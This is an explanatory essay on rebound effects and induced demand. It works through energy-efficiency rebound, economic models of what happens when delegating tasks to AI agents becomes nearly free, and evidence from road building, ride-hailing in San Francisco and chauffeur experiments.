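# Rebound effects when AI agents make delegated activity nearly free

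## What a rebound effect is and how it is measured

A rebound effect is the share of an expected saving that is lost because people do more of something when it takes less money or effort. Economists have studied it mostly in energy. For example, the owner of a more fuel-efficient car drives further, and the extra driving uses some of the fuel the engine would have saved. Something similar can happen when people delegate tasks to an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agent may send ten enquiries for the effort its user once spent on one. The user still bears a delegation cost, which is the fee plus the effort of asking and checking. When that cost is close to nothing, users have little reason to limit how much they delegate.

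A self-driving car that has dropped its owner in a city centre can wait in a paid garage, or it can drive home empty, park for free and come back later. *The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (Millard-Ball, 2019) compares the costs of these options for downtown San Francisco, where paid parking averages $2.94 an hour and an electric car costs about $0.13 a kilometre to run. Going home is the cheapest option for about 8% of trips, mostly short stays by people who live nearby. For these trips, the detour averages five kilometres and costs about 65 cents, while three hours in a garage at the average rate would cost nearly nine dollars. Sending the car home is reasonable for the owner, but it doubles the driving because the car covers the route four times instead of twice. When Millard-Ball combined the cheapest choice for every trip, including free street parking and slow circling, with the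 new trips that cheaper parking would attract, car travel to, from and within downtown rose by 106%. Millard-Ball offers this figure as an illustration of scale, not a prediction.

The owner weighs the generalised cost of the detour, which is money plus the value of time and attention. Hardly anyone would drive themselves home and back to avoid a parking fee, because the detour would use up the time they came downtown to spend. Automation removes the driver's time from this cost but doesn't change the price of electricity. Elasticity measures how strongly people respond to such a change, as the percentage change in how much they do something for a one percent change in its cost. Millard-Ball assumed an elasticity of −0.3 for parking, so a 10% cut in the price brings roughly 3% more car trips. Trips that nobody would have made at the old cost are called induced demand.

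The drivers stuck behind the empty car bear an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. A road is a shared resource, meaning that many people draw on its limited capacity, and one more car delays each of the others slightly. Owners aren't charged for the delay their cars cause, so the total can grow large even if nobody makes a foolish choice.

### The formula

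Researchers who disagree about almost everything else use the same ratio. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, and Heun, Semieniuk and Brockway (2025), in *Energetic and Economic Aspects of Rebound, Part I*, both write it in this form:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Engineers calculate the expected saving by assuming that people will behave as before, and the actual saving is what remains after people adjust. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kilowatt-hours, but the household runs it a little more, which uses an extra 1 kilowatt-hour, so the rebound is 10% of the expected saving.

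Suppose a new method cuts the energy needed per task by 20%, and people respond by doing 10% more tasks. Total use is 0.80 × 1.10 = 0.88 of the old level. The saving is 12% instead of the expected 20%, so the rebound is 1 − 12/20, or 40%. If activity rises by 25%, total use is 0.80 × 1.25 = 1.00 of the old level, and nothing is saved. If activity rises by more than that, the rebound exceeds 100% and total use increases, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox.

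The larger the efficiency gain, the more activity must grow before backfire begins. For a fractional saving *s* per task, the growth must exceed *s* ÷ (1 − *s*). Activity must therefore more than double if energy per task halves, and exceed ten times its old level if energy per task falls by 90%. Even a large rise in activity is weak evidence of backfire until one knows how much energy each task used to consume.

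Since actual savings are hard to observe, most researchers estimate an elasticity and convert it to a rebound. If a 1% gain in efficiency makes a service 1% cheaper to run, and the elasticity is −0.5, people use about 0.5% more of the service. Energy use then falls by about 0.5% instead of 1%, so the rebound is 50%. The conversion is exact only for small changes. If the running cost falls by 20% and the elasticity stays at −0.5, the rebound is about 47%. The conversion also depends on people responding to a more efficient machine just as they would to cheaper fuel. Gillingham and colleagues cite studies of car travel that variously found the response to efficiency to be weaker, equal or stronger.

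The saving that would have happened without a rebound can't be measured directly, so estimates depend on what energy use is compared with. A household that is getting richer will drive more however efficient its car is, and an analyst who compares this year with last will count that growth as rebound. *Optimal Consumption and Investment with Energy-Efficiency Adoption* (2026) instead defines the effect against a counterfactual in which the household never made the investment. Gillingham and colleagues note that public policy is harder to assess, because a rule that forces manufacturers to build efficient products may also make them more expensive, smaller or heavier. The change in energy use then combines responses to the efficiency gain with responses to these other changes.

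Delegated tasks pose a more basic problem, because the rebound ratio divides by an expected saving that may not exist. A self-driving car that goes home empty uses more road per trip than one that parks. Nobody expected it to save road space, so the sensible measure is the added distance. The same holds wherever an AI agent saves its user time but puts the load on somebody else's website or office. "Induced demand" is the better term in such cases, and a percentage rebound means little unless the analyst names the resource whose use was expected to fall.

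### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

Direct rebound is extra use of the thing that became cheaper, such as driving more after buying a more efficient car. It is the easiest kind to study. *The rebound effect in road transport*, an OECD meta-analysis of 1,138 estimates from 76 studies, puts it at about 12% in the short run and 32% in the long run, when people have had time to make bigger changes.

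Indirect rebound comes from how people spend the money they save. A driver who spends less on fuel may put the money towards a flight, which uses a lot of energy, or towards books, which use little. Stern cites an estimate that puts combined direct and indirect rebound for British households at 41% for measures that save gas at home, 48% for electricity and 78% for vehicle fuel. Some researchers also count the energy used to make the more efficient device. Because researchers include different effects, two published figures for "indirect rebound" may not cover the same thing.

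People can spend saved time as well as saved money. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, call this a time rebound and apply it to AI. For example, someone whose robot does the vacuuming may spend the free hour reading a book or driving to the shops. This is probably the most important indirect effect of delegation, because time is the main thing the user gets back, but it is very hard to trace.

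Economy-wide rebound includes the direct and indirect effects plus those that work through markets. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) describes how, when many people switch to efficient cars, demand for petrol falls and lowers its price, which encourages other people to burn more of it. Higher productivity can also make the whole economy grow, and energy use with it. Other market effects reduce rebound. Energy suppliers use a lot of energy themselves, so they need less when demand falls. If falling profits lead them to invest less, prices later rise again. Rebound can in principle even be negative, meaning that energy use falls by more than the engineer expected.

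### From Jevons to the present dispute

Heun and colleagues trace the idea to 1838, when Parkes wrote that burning coal more efficiently would enlarge the steam engine's field of operations. The famous version came in 1865, when English leaders feared that the country would run out of coal and hoped that better engines would make the supply last longer. The economist William Stanley Jevons replied in *The Coal Question* that efficiency would not reduce consumption: "The very contrary is the truth." An engine that needed less coal made power cheaper, so mines, factories, railways and shipping companies would find new uses for it. Jevons also predicted that coal would run out and the economy would suffer, but, as Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* points out, the country found other sources of energy.

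Economists largely forgot the argument until the oil crises of the 1970s, when governments began to require more efficient cars and appliances. Khazzoom warned in 1980 that growing demand could offset the gains from such rules. Brookes also expected large rebounds, while Lovins and Grubb expected small ones. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a capable chatbot cheaply, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox to predict that AI use would soar as it became cheaper. Planet Money pointed out that people buying more of something when its price falls is ordinary demand. It becomes a paradox only if they buy so much more that total consumption of the underlying resource rises.

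Almost everyone now accepts that rebound exists, but researchers disagree about its size across a whole economy. In 2013 Gillingham and three co-authors argued in *Nature* that it was at most 60% and that talk of backfire was a distraction. Their later review still found little support for backfire, but also found that understanding of the macroeconomic effects is limited. Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies and concluded that economy-wide rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings. Stern considers some estimates near 100% among the more credible, but says there is still no definitive answer.

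A simple model by Saunders, which Stern sets out, shows where much of the disagreement comes from. In the short run,

rebound = σ ÷ (1 − *S*)

where *S* is energy's share of total costs and σ measures how readily firms use energy in place of labour and machinery when energy becomes effectively cheaper. With σ at 0.7 and energy at a tenth of costs, rebound is about 78%. Lemoine, working with a much more detailed model of the United States in which the average σ is only 0.33, gets 38%. Put 0.33 into Saunders's formula and the answer is 37%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the near match is partly luck, but a good deal clearly hangs on one parameter that economists find notoriously hard to estimate. Local circumstances matter too. Brockway and colleagues compare two simulations of a 5% efficiency gain, one giving roughly 30% for the United Kingdom and the other more than 100% for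 Scotland, and attribute most of the gap to Scotland's large electricity exports.

Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, estimated the rebound from historical data instead. He used a statistical model of American energy use, economic activity and oil prices from 1976 to 2024, in which the relations between them could change over time. Energy use fell after an efficiency gain, then rose again until almost the whole saving was gone in about three years. Most of his rebound estimates are just below 100%, and they clearly exceed it, which is called backfire, only around the 1990s.

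That figure is uncertain. Santetti's model has no direct measure of efficiency, so he treats any drop in energy use that activity and prices do not explain as an efficiency gain. A mild winter could cause such a drop, and energy use would rise again afterwards without any rebound effect. He also removes the long-run trend from the energy series before estimating, and a detrended series tends to return to its average after any disturbance, which pushes the result towards 100%. Stern writes of an earlier study of this type, which he co-wrote, that it is easy to question whether it really isolated an efficiency improvement. On balance, the evidence for losing around half of the expected savings, or more, is stronger than the evidence for routine backfire. All of this evidence concerns energy, and none of the percentages carries over to AI agents.

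### More activity, more resource use, and harm

It takes separate evidence to show that people do more of an activity, that the activity uses more resources, and that people are worse off as a result. People arguing about rebound often infer each of these claims from the one before. In the worked example above, energy use fell by 12% even though people did 10% more of the activity.

The result also depends on which resource is counted. Brockway and colleagues cite a simulation of Swedish households in which efficiency improvements lowered the economy's energy use, with a rebound of about 40%, but raised its carbon emissions. Swedish electricity is low in carbon, so saving it avoided few emissions, and the activity that replaced it emitted more.

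People can be better off even when their resource use rises. A household that runs its new air conditioner for longer does so because it prefers a cooler house, and that comfort is a benefit. Gillingham and colleagues conclude that rebound lowers total welfare only if the external costs of the extra use outweigh the private gains. *Optimal Consumption and Investment with Energy-Efficiency Adoption* uses the same accounting. In that paper, the rebound is optimal for the investor, and the total change in welfare is the investor's gain plus the change in social cost.

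For the car that drives home, this means comparing the roughly eight dollars its owner saves with what everybody else loses. The garage loses its fee, although somebody else can now use the space. How much time other drivers lose depends almost entirely on the traffic. Late at night, a car driving five kilometres empty delays nobody. At rush hour, on streets already close to capacity, a few thousand owners making the same individually sensible choice could cause one another delays worth more than they save on parking.

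## What economic theory predicts when delegation becomes nearly free

A more efficient engine makes each mile cheaper to fuel, but someone still has to spend time driving. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006) point out in *The Rebound Effect* that studies of household energy use often leave out this time. They build on a model by the economist Gary Becker, in which households combine purchased goods with their own time to produce what they want. A home-cooked meal, for example, takes gas, ingredients and an hour in the kitchen.

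Taiebat, Stolper and Xu (2019), in *Forecasting the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Energy Use*, apply the same idea to driving. A household in their model has limited money and limited time, but it can turn time into money by working, so an hour in the car costs it an hour's wages. The price of a mile is therefore

price per mile = fuel cost per mile + (hours per mile × hourly wage)

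By one set of figures, time makes up 45% of the variable cost of car travel and fuel only 19%. Self-driving cars reduce the time cost, which is more than twice the fuel cost that better engines reduce.

Delegation also raises the limit on how many tasks a person can get done in a day. Someone who spends 15 minutes on each task can do at most 64 in a 16-hour day, however little each one costs. An agent can work on many tasks at once while its user is asleep.

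Transaction costs are the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing terms and checking that the other side keeps to them. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs shape how people organise firms and markets. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues observe that transaction costs are often costs of human labour, and that AI agents could do much of this work very cheaply. People usually want to finish bargaining quickly because their time is scarce. An agent is limited by computing power instead, so in January 2026 it could already be negotiating a rental for the summer of 2027, alongside many other negotiations. Shahidi and colleagues think the larger effect may come from things people would never have attempted themselves, because agents lower the threshold of "worth doing".

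A single instruction can also set off many actions. When someone asks for the best price on a sofa, the agent may contact forty shops. Schieferdecker's *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes how agents in software development handle a complex task through a sequence of model calls, tool calls and checks. She cites a study in which a team of coding agents spent 59.4% of its tokens, the units of text that language models process and users are billed for, on reviewing code. The load on everyone else is the number of tasks multiplied by the number of requests per task, and delegation can raise both.

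### A worked example

Suppose that getting a quote from a company takes 15 minutes and costs ten cents. At $20 an hour, the time is worth $5, so the generalised cost is $5.10. An agent reduces this to $0.20, made up of a ten-cent fee and 18 seconds of the user's attention, worth another ten cents.

If the elasticity is constant, the change in the number of tasks is

new tasks ÷ old tasks = (new cost ÷ old cost)^elasticity

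With an elasticity of −0.4, the number of tasks rises about 3.7-fold. With −1, it rises 25.5-fold, and users spend as much in total as they did before. An ordinary efficiency gain would have a much smaller effect. If the company had only halved the ten-cent charge, the full cost would have fallen from $5.10 to $5.05, and at −0.4 people would have done 0.4% more tasks. The −0.4 figure is close to Taiebat and colleagues' estimate for driving, but the elasticity for delegated tasks could be quite different.

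If the agent sends five requests for each task where its user would have sent one, companies receive about 18 times as many requests at an elasticity of −0.4. To keep their total costs level, they would have to cut the cost of handling each request by about 95%. A company that answers with its own AI system might manage that, but a court probably couldn't, because a judge still has to read the filings.

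### Where the growth stops

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption of constant elasticity. Under that assumption, every tenfold cut in cost multiplies the number of tasks by another 2.5, so demand grows without limit as the cost approaches zero. Taiebat and colleagues make the same assumption because it clarifies the role of fuel and time costs, but they describe it as a special case unlikely to hold in reality. Researchers mostly estimate elasticities from modest price differences, and a 96% cut is far outside that range.

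If demand instead followed a straight line, users would respond just as strongly to small changes around the old cost, but they would want only a finite number of tasks even if tasks were free. With an elasticity of −0.4 at the old cost, that limit is 1.4 times the old number of tasks.

| Demand | Tasks, as a multiple of the old number | Requests, at five per task | Cut in cost per request needed to keep the receiver's total level |
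|---|---|---|---|
| Constant elasticity, −0.4 | 3.7 | 18 | 95% |
| Constant elasticity, −1 | 25.5 | 128 | 99% |
| Straight line, −0.4 at the old cost | 1.4 | 7 | 86% |
| Straight line, −1 at the old cost | 2.0 | 10 | 90% |

The curved and straight versions differ 13-fold in the number of requests at −1, but an analyst with data only from around the old cost couldn't tell them apart. Even the most cautious row has seven times as many requests as before, mainly because agents make five requests per task. For the receiver, how agents carry out a task may matter more than how many extra tasks people think of.

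Demand levels off when people have enough of something, which economists call satiation. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell expect the rebound from better heating to shrink rapidly once a home is warmer than 22°C. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) makes a similar point about offices, where cheaper heating and scheduling hardly increase demand for building space. Demand for sofa quotes probably levels off too, but demand for job applications and bids may not, because their senders are competing with one another. A job seeker who would have been content with ten applications has a reason to send fifty if everyone else does.

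The number of tasks also grows less when each one still needs something scarce, often the user's attention. If the user in the example spends three minutes checking each result, the delegation cost is $1.10 instead of $0.20, and at an elasticity of −0.4 the number of tasks rises 1.8-fold instead of 3.7-fold. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which considers whether cheap AI evaluation will lead organisations to evaluate far more, treats the Jevons effect as a hypothesis that holds only if there is a lot of unmet demand and the other costs of using an evaluation don't dominate. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds the cost of mistakes. When an agent signs contracts or files documents with a regulator, the expected liability can be far larger than the computing bill, and it doesn't fall as chips improve.

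These burdens hold back the sender only if they fall on the sender. Carelessly signing a contract can ruin a firm, but a careless enquiry mostly wastes the time of whoever answers it. Busy people may also check less. In the model of *Queue & AI* (2026), reviewers with a long queue inspect fewer of the AI's outputs and spend less time on each one, so a shortage of attention can reduce quality instead of volume.

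### Overloading a shared resource

Suppose many people share a service that gets slower and less helpful as they use it more. When they send *n* requests in total, each request is worth 10 − 0.1*n* to its sender and costs nothing to send.

People keep sending requests as long as another one is worth anything to them, so they stop at *n* = 100, where each request is worth zero and the total gain is zero. The total gain peaks at 250 when *n* = 50 and each request is worth 5. Someone who sends the 51st request gains 4.9 but lowers the value of the other 50 by 0.1 each, a loss of 5. The sender doesn't notice this loss because it is spread over everybody else.

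A charge of 5 per request makes people stop at 50 requests. The senders are then no better off than they were at 100, because the charge equals what each request is worth to them. The gain of 250 goes to whoever collects the charge. The senders benefit only if they get the money back or it is spent on something they want, such as more capacity.

Before agents, effort limited requests as the charge does, but wastefully. If each request had taken time and trouble equivalent to a charge of 5, people would also have stopped at 50 requests, but their effort would have used up the entire gain of 250. With an agent doing the work, they make 100 requests, and crowding uses up the gain instead. So in this model, delegation saves people a great deal of work but leaves them exactly as well off as before. Hadfield and Koh ask in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) whether such congestion could erase the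 gains from cheaper search. Here it erases all of them, but only because every user is the same. If some people value a request more than others do, they keep part of the gain.

Agents might also solve the problem by negotiating with one another. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, says that AI is collapsing transaction costs and envisions agents that can "cheaply mobilise, negotiate, and verify" for the people they represent. Coase's later work gives this idea some support, since it implies that people who can bargain cheaply over clearly defined rights will settle their externalities without a government. But cheap bargaining doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. If all the users agreed to stop at 50, each of them could still gain 4.9 by sending one more. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches the same result for firms whose automation harms other firms.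 Even with costless negotiation, each firm does better by automating, regardless of what the others do. An agreement among many users would therefore need enforcement as well. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make enforcement cheaper too, so agents might still solve the problem this way.

### Effort as a screen and a signal

Some requests matter much more than others, although they are all equally good in the crowding model. The effort of making a request used to help separate the important ones from the rest.

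*Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) defines an "ordeal" as a burden that applicants must bear to qualify for a benefit and that has no use in itself. Suppose one applicant would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another only 10. An ordeal that reduces each applicant's well-being by 11 units deters the second, while the first still gains 89, and nobody has to investigate either claim. Nichols and Zeckhauser suggest that the tedious paperwork in many welfare programmes may have this effect. If an AI agent does the paperwork and reduces the burden to half a unit, both people apply.

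Whether that is a loss depends on what it costs to serve them. If each award costs the programme *k* units, the net gain is 89 − *k* with the ordeal and 110 − 2*k* without it, so the ordeal is worth having only if *k* is more than 21. If *k* is lower, society is better off letting both apply.

The effort of filling in a form can screen out applicants even if nobody reads it. Effort can also work as a signal, when the receiver sees it and infers something about the sender. Michael Spence showed in 1973 that this requires the effort to be a greater burden for some people than for others. Suppose a job is worth 10 to every applicant, and the burden of writing a carefully tailored letter is 4 for a serious applicant and 12 for a half-hearted one. Only the serious applicant writes the letter, so the employer can rely on it as a sign of seriousness. If an AI system reduces the burden to 0.5 for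 everyone, all the applicants send one and the employer learns nothing from the letters.

The signal fails here because the letter now costs both applicants the same. If AI had instead cut each applicant's cost to a tenth, to 0.4 and 1.2, the employer could have told them apart again by demanding ten times as much, and the applicants would have saved nothing. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) analyses an intermediate case, in which AI helps weaker applicants more and so narrows the cost gap without closing it. Stronger applicants may then have to produce much more to stand out. The employer can still learn everyone's ability exactly, but the extra work can cost more than the AI saved.

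If standing out takes too much effort, strong and weak applicants send the same signal and the employer has to rely on other information. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) studies employers who see credentials and work history but must judge other qualities from material that applicants can embellish. When skill at embellishing has nothing to do with the job, the more applicants differ in it, the closer the best hiring rule for society comes to using credentials and work history alone. This disadvantages capable people with thin records. Qian and Yu propose admitting applicants with strong records directly and offering some of the others a demanding written route. A later section covers the evidence that hiring signals have weakened.

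Losing a signal also has an upside, because signals take resources to produce. In Vaccari's model, society can gain when everyone sends the same easily produced letter, if the savings outweigh the cost of developing the AI and the harm from less accurate assessments. Qian and Yu find that once written material no longer affects who gets hired, dropping the requirement to submit it can make society better off.

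### The value of the extra activity

In the quote example, if the elasticity is a constant −0.4, lowering the cost of a task from $5.10 to $0.20 leads people to do about 265 more tasks for every 100 they did before. Each extra task is worth something between those two amounts to its user. Adding up the differences between worth and cost along the demand curve gives users a gain of about $238, or 90 cents per extra task, on top of the $490 they save on the original 100. The extra tasks therefore cost other people more than users gain from them if the average cost to others is above roughly 90 cents per task.

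At five requests per task, the extra tasks do net harm if each request costs other people more than about 18 cents, which a clerk paid $20 an hour earns in 32 seconds. The extra activity could easily be a net loss if a person has to read each request, but a web server can usually answer one for much less than a cent. The estimate leaves out any benefit to the receiver, and a shop may well benefit from another enquiry. It also measures value by what people would pay, which understates how much a request matters to a poor person.

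Shahidi and colleagues describe benefits beyond the single request. Many people choose a phone contract that doesn't suit how they use their phone, and the phone company profits from the mistake. An agent that compared every contract would make it harder for companies to profit this way. Agents could also make it practical to use better methods of matching people. Economists have known since 1962 how to match two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. But the method requires everyone to rank all their options, which few people have the patience for. An agent could draw up the ranking from a short description of what its user wants.

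The strongest reason to welcome extra requests is that the effort of applying often deterred people who were entitled to help. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) divides the burden of dealing with a government office into the mental work of understanding the rules, the practical work of completing each step and the emotional strain of repeated contact. Agents can reduce all three, so the paper predicts that requests will rise. Some of the new applicants will be eligible people who previously found the process too daunting.

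Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument works best when the burden is time, because an hour is worth more to a high earner than to someone in need. Deshpande and Li show in the appendix to *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019) that the same kind of model can give the opposite result when the burden is mental. The people who struggle most with a confusing form may be the ones who most need the benefit.

Deshpande and Li's study of US disability benefits suggests that this happens in practice. When the Social Security Administration closed field offices, where people could get help with their applications, applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10% but the number of recipients fell by 16%. If the closures had mainly discouraged people with weak claims, the number of recipients would have fallen by less than applications did. The losses were largest among people with moderately severe conditions and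 among those with little education.

Nichols and Zeckhauser had suggested that a work requirement could serve as a mild ordeal. *Screening Out the Needy* (Cai, Kim and Leung, 2026) studied one such requirement. After the Great Recession, some US counties again required childless adults under 50 to work or train for about 20 hours a week to keep their food stamps. The paper compared people in their late forties with people just over the age limit, in counties that had brought the rule back and counties that hadn't. The rule cut participation by 7%, didn't raise employment, and disproportionately pushed out people with lower incomes.

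Cai and colleagues estimate that participants lost $2.19 for each dollar the government saved. The estimate falls to $1.27 under the standard assumption that those who left hardly valued the benefit. Cai and colleagues count the full loss because some people can't meet or document the requirement, however much they need the food. Other studies have found ordeals that do select the neediest, so the effect varies by programme. An agent can't work the 20 hours for its user, but it could help with the documents.

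However, more applications can also make it harder to apply. Deshpande and Li found that when some offices closed, crowding at the remaining ones seemed to discourage applicants more than longer journeys or a lack of information did. Applications written by agents could crowd offices in the same way, and would then probably discourage many people who have no agent and need help from staff.

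## Travel studies: new roads, cheaper driving and hired drivers

Transport researchers have studied for decades how people respond when an activity takes less of their time. A new lane shortens trips without making fuel cheaper. A hired driver saves more effort, because the driver does the driving and can run errands while the car's owner stays at home, much as an AI agent would.

### Why new roads fill up

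In 1962 Anthony Downs suggested that traffic on city highways grows in proportion to the space available. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, tested this with federal records of interstate highways in 228 US metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Their explanation works like the crowding model in the previous section. A new lane relieves congestion, so people make trips that weren't worthwhile before, until the extra cars slow traffic again.

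The records alone don't prove this. Over those 20 years the length of interstate lanes grew by about 12%, while the traffic on an average lane nearly doubled, so most of the growth in traffic had other causes. Governments may also build roads where they expect traffic to grow, in which case the growth would be part of the reason for the roads. Or they may build roads to help declining cities, which would hide some of the effect of roads on traffic.

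When Duranton and Turner compared metropolitan areas with similar populations and geography, they found that 1% more interstate lanes went with 0.86% more driving on interstates. When they compared each area with itself ten years earlier, which removes any permanent differences between areas, the figure was 1.00%.

Their third method, which they trust most, uses instrumental variables, which are things that influenced where roads went but have no other connection with today's traffic. Duranton and Turner used a 1947 plan for the interstate network, a map of railway lines from 1898 and the routes of expeditions between 1835 and 1850. All three help to predict where the interstates are, since many old railway lines became roads and explorers looked for easy ways across the country. But a railway company in 1898 can hardly have anticipated how much people would drive a century later. Using only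 the differences in road space that these maps predict, they found that 1% more lanes caused 1.03% more driving.

The exact figure is uncertain, with a margin of error from about 0.8 to 1.25. The method also depends on adjusting properly for population, because big cities were assigned more roads under the 1947 plan and have more traffic anyway. Using only the 1947 plan gives an estimate of 1.10, while using only the exploration routes gives 0.75. It is safer to conclude that traffic takes up most of the new road space than that it takes up exactly all of it.

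Duranton and Turner also estimated where the extra traffic came from:

| Source | Share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Trucks and other commercial driving | 19–29% |
| More driving by residents | 9–39% |
| People moving to the area | 5–21% |
| Traffic diverted from other major roads | 0–10% |

The four sources together would explain only a third of the increase if each were at the bottom of its range, and nearly all of it if each were at the top. The range for residents is wide because the household surveys didn't record which roads people used. Diversion accounts for little of the increase, so most of the traffic was additional for the area. Some of it wasn't additional for the country, because people who move to a city would otherwise have driven somewhere else.

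If roads fill up whenever there is space, taking some drivers off them shouldn't reduce traffic for long either. Duranton and Turner tested this by looking at buses, and found no consistent evidence that areas with more buses had less interstate traffic. They couldn't test rail separately, because too few areas had it. The result suggests that when some people use less of a crowded resource, others may take their place.

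In later work, *If you build it, they will drive*, Hymel (2019) also found an exactly proportional increase in traffic, and estimated that drivers get faster trips for about five years before speeds return to their old level. Chang, Indra and Maiti (2020), in *Does building highways reduce traffic congestion?*, took up the problem that cities may differ in ways the data don't capture.

Applying the average to a single project is more controversial. UCLA ITS, a transport research institute at the University of California, describes a calculator that does this for planners. For 20 new lane miles in the Riverside–San Bernardino area, it predicts 100.9 million extra vehicle miles a year, or about 13,800 vehicles per lane each day. An elasticity of one implies that new lanes will be as busy as the area's existing ones. That traffic estimate may be far too high for a road on the edge of town and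 too low for one that relieves a bottleneck.

### Cheaper fuel and saved time

Driving increases much less in response to better fuel economy than to new roads. By the OECD estimates given earlier, a 10% improvement in fuel economy leads to roughly 1% more driving at first and 3% more eventually. When a city gets 10% more interstate lanes, interstate traffic grows by about 10%.

In the figures that Taiebat and colleagues used, fuel makes up 19% of the variable cost of driving and time makes up 45%. Making fuel 10% cheaper therefore lowers the generalised cost of a mile, which counts both money and time, by 1.9%, while making the trip 10% quicker lowers it by 4.5%. If drivers care only about this total, they should respond about 2.4 times as strongly to time savings as to fuel savings. In the long run, they would then drive about 3% more if fuel were 10% cheaper and 7–8% more if trips were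 10% quicker.

However, the two kinds of study measure different things. Trips aren't 10% quicker in a city with 10% more lanes. The road figure also covers only interstates and includes traffic from trucks and newcomers. In the household surveys that Duranton and Turner used, 10% more interstate lanes led residents to drive only about 1% more across all roads, which is no larger than the short-run response to fuel costs.

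Yet in an earlier version of the paper, Duranton and Turner estimated that demand for driving across a whole city is very elastic. Both findings can be true, because the city's total also includes driving by firms that send more trucks and by people who move in. A prediction based only on the habits of existing residents would have missed most of the increase. A forecast of AI agents' activity that considered only today's users could be too low for the same reason.

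### Ride-hailing in San Francisco

Passengers who use services such as Uber and Lyft don't have to drive or park, but they still pay a fare and sit through the trip. *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (Erhardt, Roy and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much these services added to San Francisco's traffic between 2010, when hardly anyone used them, and 2016.

The city also gained 71,000 residents and 158,000 jobs in those years, so Erhardt and colleagues had to estimate what traffic would have been like without ride-hailing. They used the city's computer model of travel, which planners had calibrated to 2010 conditions and which did not include ride-hailing. They ran it with the population, jobs and roads of 2016, and compared its predictions with actual speeds from GPS data.

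The researchers located ride-hailing cars by collecting the positions of available cars from the two companies' data feeds every five seconds for six weeks. A car disappeared from the feed when its driver accepted a ride and reappeared after the drop-off, so they could infer where each trip began and ended. They matched these trips to about 1,450 stretches of road in up to five periods of the day. Traffic had slowed by more than the model predicted, especially on the streets and at the times with the most ride-hailing.

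Erhardt and colleagues estimate that each ride-hailing car replaced 0.31 other cars, so it added a net 0.69 cars to the road. Stops at the kerb caused further delay. A passenger takes about a minute to get in or out, but each stop on a major street disturbed the nearest lane for almost two and a half minutes because traffic needed time to recover.

| Change from 2010 to 2016 | Without ride-hailing (estimated) | With ride-hailing |
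|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles travelled | +7% | +13% |
| Hours lost to delay | +22% | +62% |
| Average speed | −4% | −13% |

These results imply that ride-hailing caused about 44% of the increase in miles and 64% of the increase in delay. Its share of the delay is larger because the cars were concentrated downtown, where each additional vehicle adds the most delay. An earlier report by the same team attributed half of the slowdown to ride-hailing, according to the University of Kentucky's *Uber, Lyft Contributing to Congestion in Major US City*, and people often quote that figure.

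The main risk is that something else slowed the same streets. More home deliveries could have done so, and the city's model didn't account for a shift to online shopping. But deliveries would explain the result only if they grew most where and when ride-hailing was busiest, which seems unlikely for parcels but more plausible for restaurant meals.

An earlier study found that congestion fell in US urban areas after Uber arrived. Erhardt and colleagues point out that it recorded only whether Uber was operating in an area, not how much people used it or where. But San Francisco, which they studied, is unusually dense and has good public transport, so the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

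Two features of ride-hailing make it a useful guide to self-driving cars. In surveys cited by Erhardt and colleagues, 43% to 61% of ride-hailing trips either replaced walking, cycling or public transport or would not otherwise have happened. About 20% of ride-hailing miles in San Francisco were empty, with no passenger in the car. A later section covers empty miles for robotaxis.

### Two experiments with chauffeurs

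To get closer to full delegation, researchers at the University of California gave people a chauffeur for their own car. The chauffeur would drive them anywhere or go out without them, as a self-driving car could.

In *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Harb, Xiao and colleagues (2018) gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area 60 hours of free driver time each in one week, and also tracked their travel in the weeks before and after. Total distance driven rose by just over 80% in the week with a driver. All 13 sent the car out without them at some point, and about a fifth of the added miles were driven with no passengers.

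One retired woman had warned the researchers that she would make a poor subject because she mostly made short trips near home. She then more than tripled her car travel. At first she attributed this to the novelty of having a chauffeur, but she then said she had taken longer trips she had wanted to make for some time.

The larger experiment ran in the Sacramento region from August 2019 to March 2020. Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, recruited 43 households that owned a car and had taken part in a 2018 travel survey. Thirty-four had a chauffeur for one week and nine for two, again for 60 hours a week. Trackers in the cars and a phone app recorded their trips. Harb and colleagues compared the chauffeur weeks with ordinary weeks before and after, and with the week each household had recorded in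 2018.

With a chauffeur, households' vehicle miles travelled (VMT), the total distance driven by all vehicles, rose by 60%. Trips by all kinds of transport rose by 25%, but the chauffeur was alone in the car for 85% of the added trips, so people themselves went out about as often as before. When they went out, they travelled further, and they used the car for trips they would otherwise have made in other ways. Public transport trips fell by about 70%, although only nine households had been using it.

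In the report's detailed results, 47.5% of the added miles were empty. The summary gives the share as more than half, which is reached only by including another 6.1% of the miles, on which the chauffeur drove children, friends or relatives without an adult from the household.

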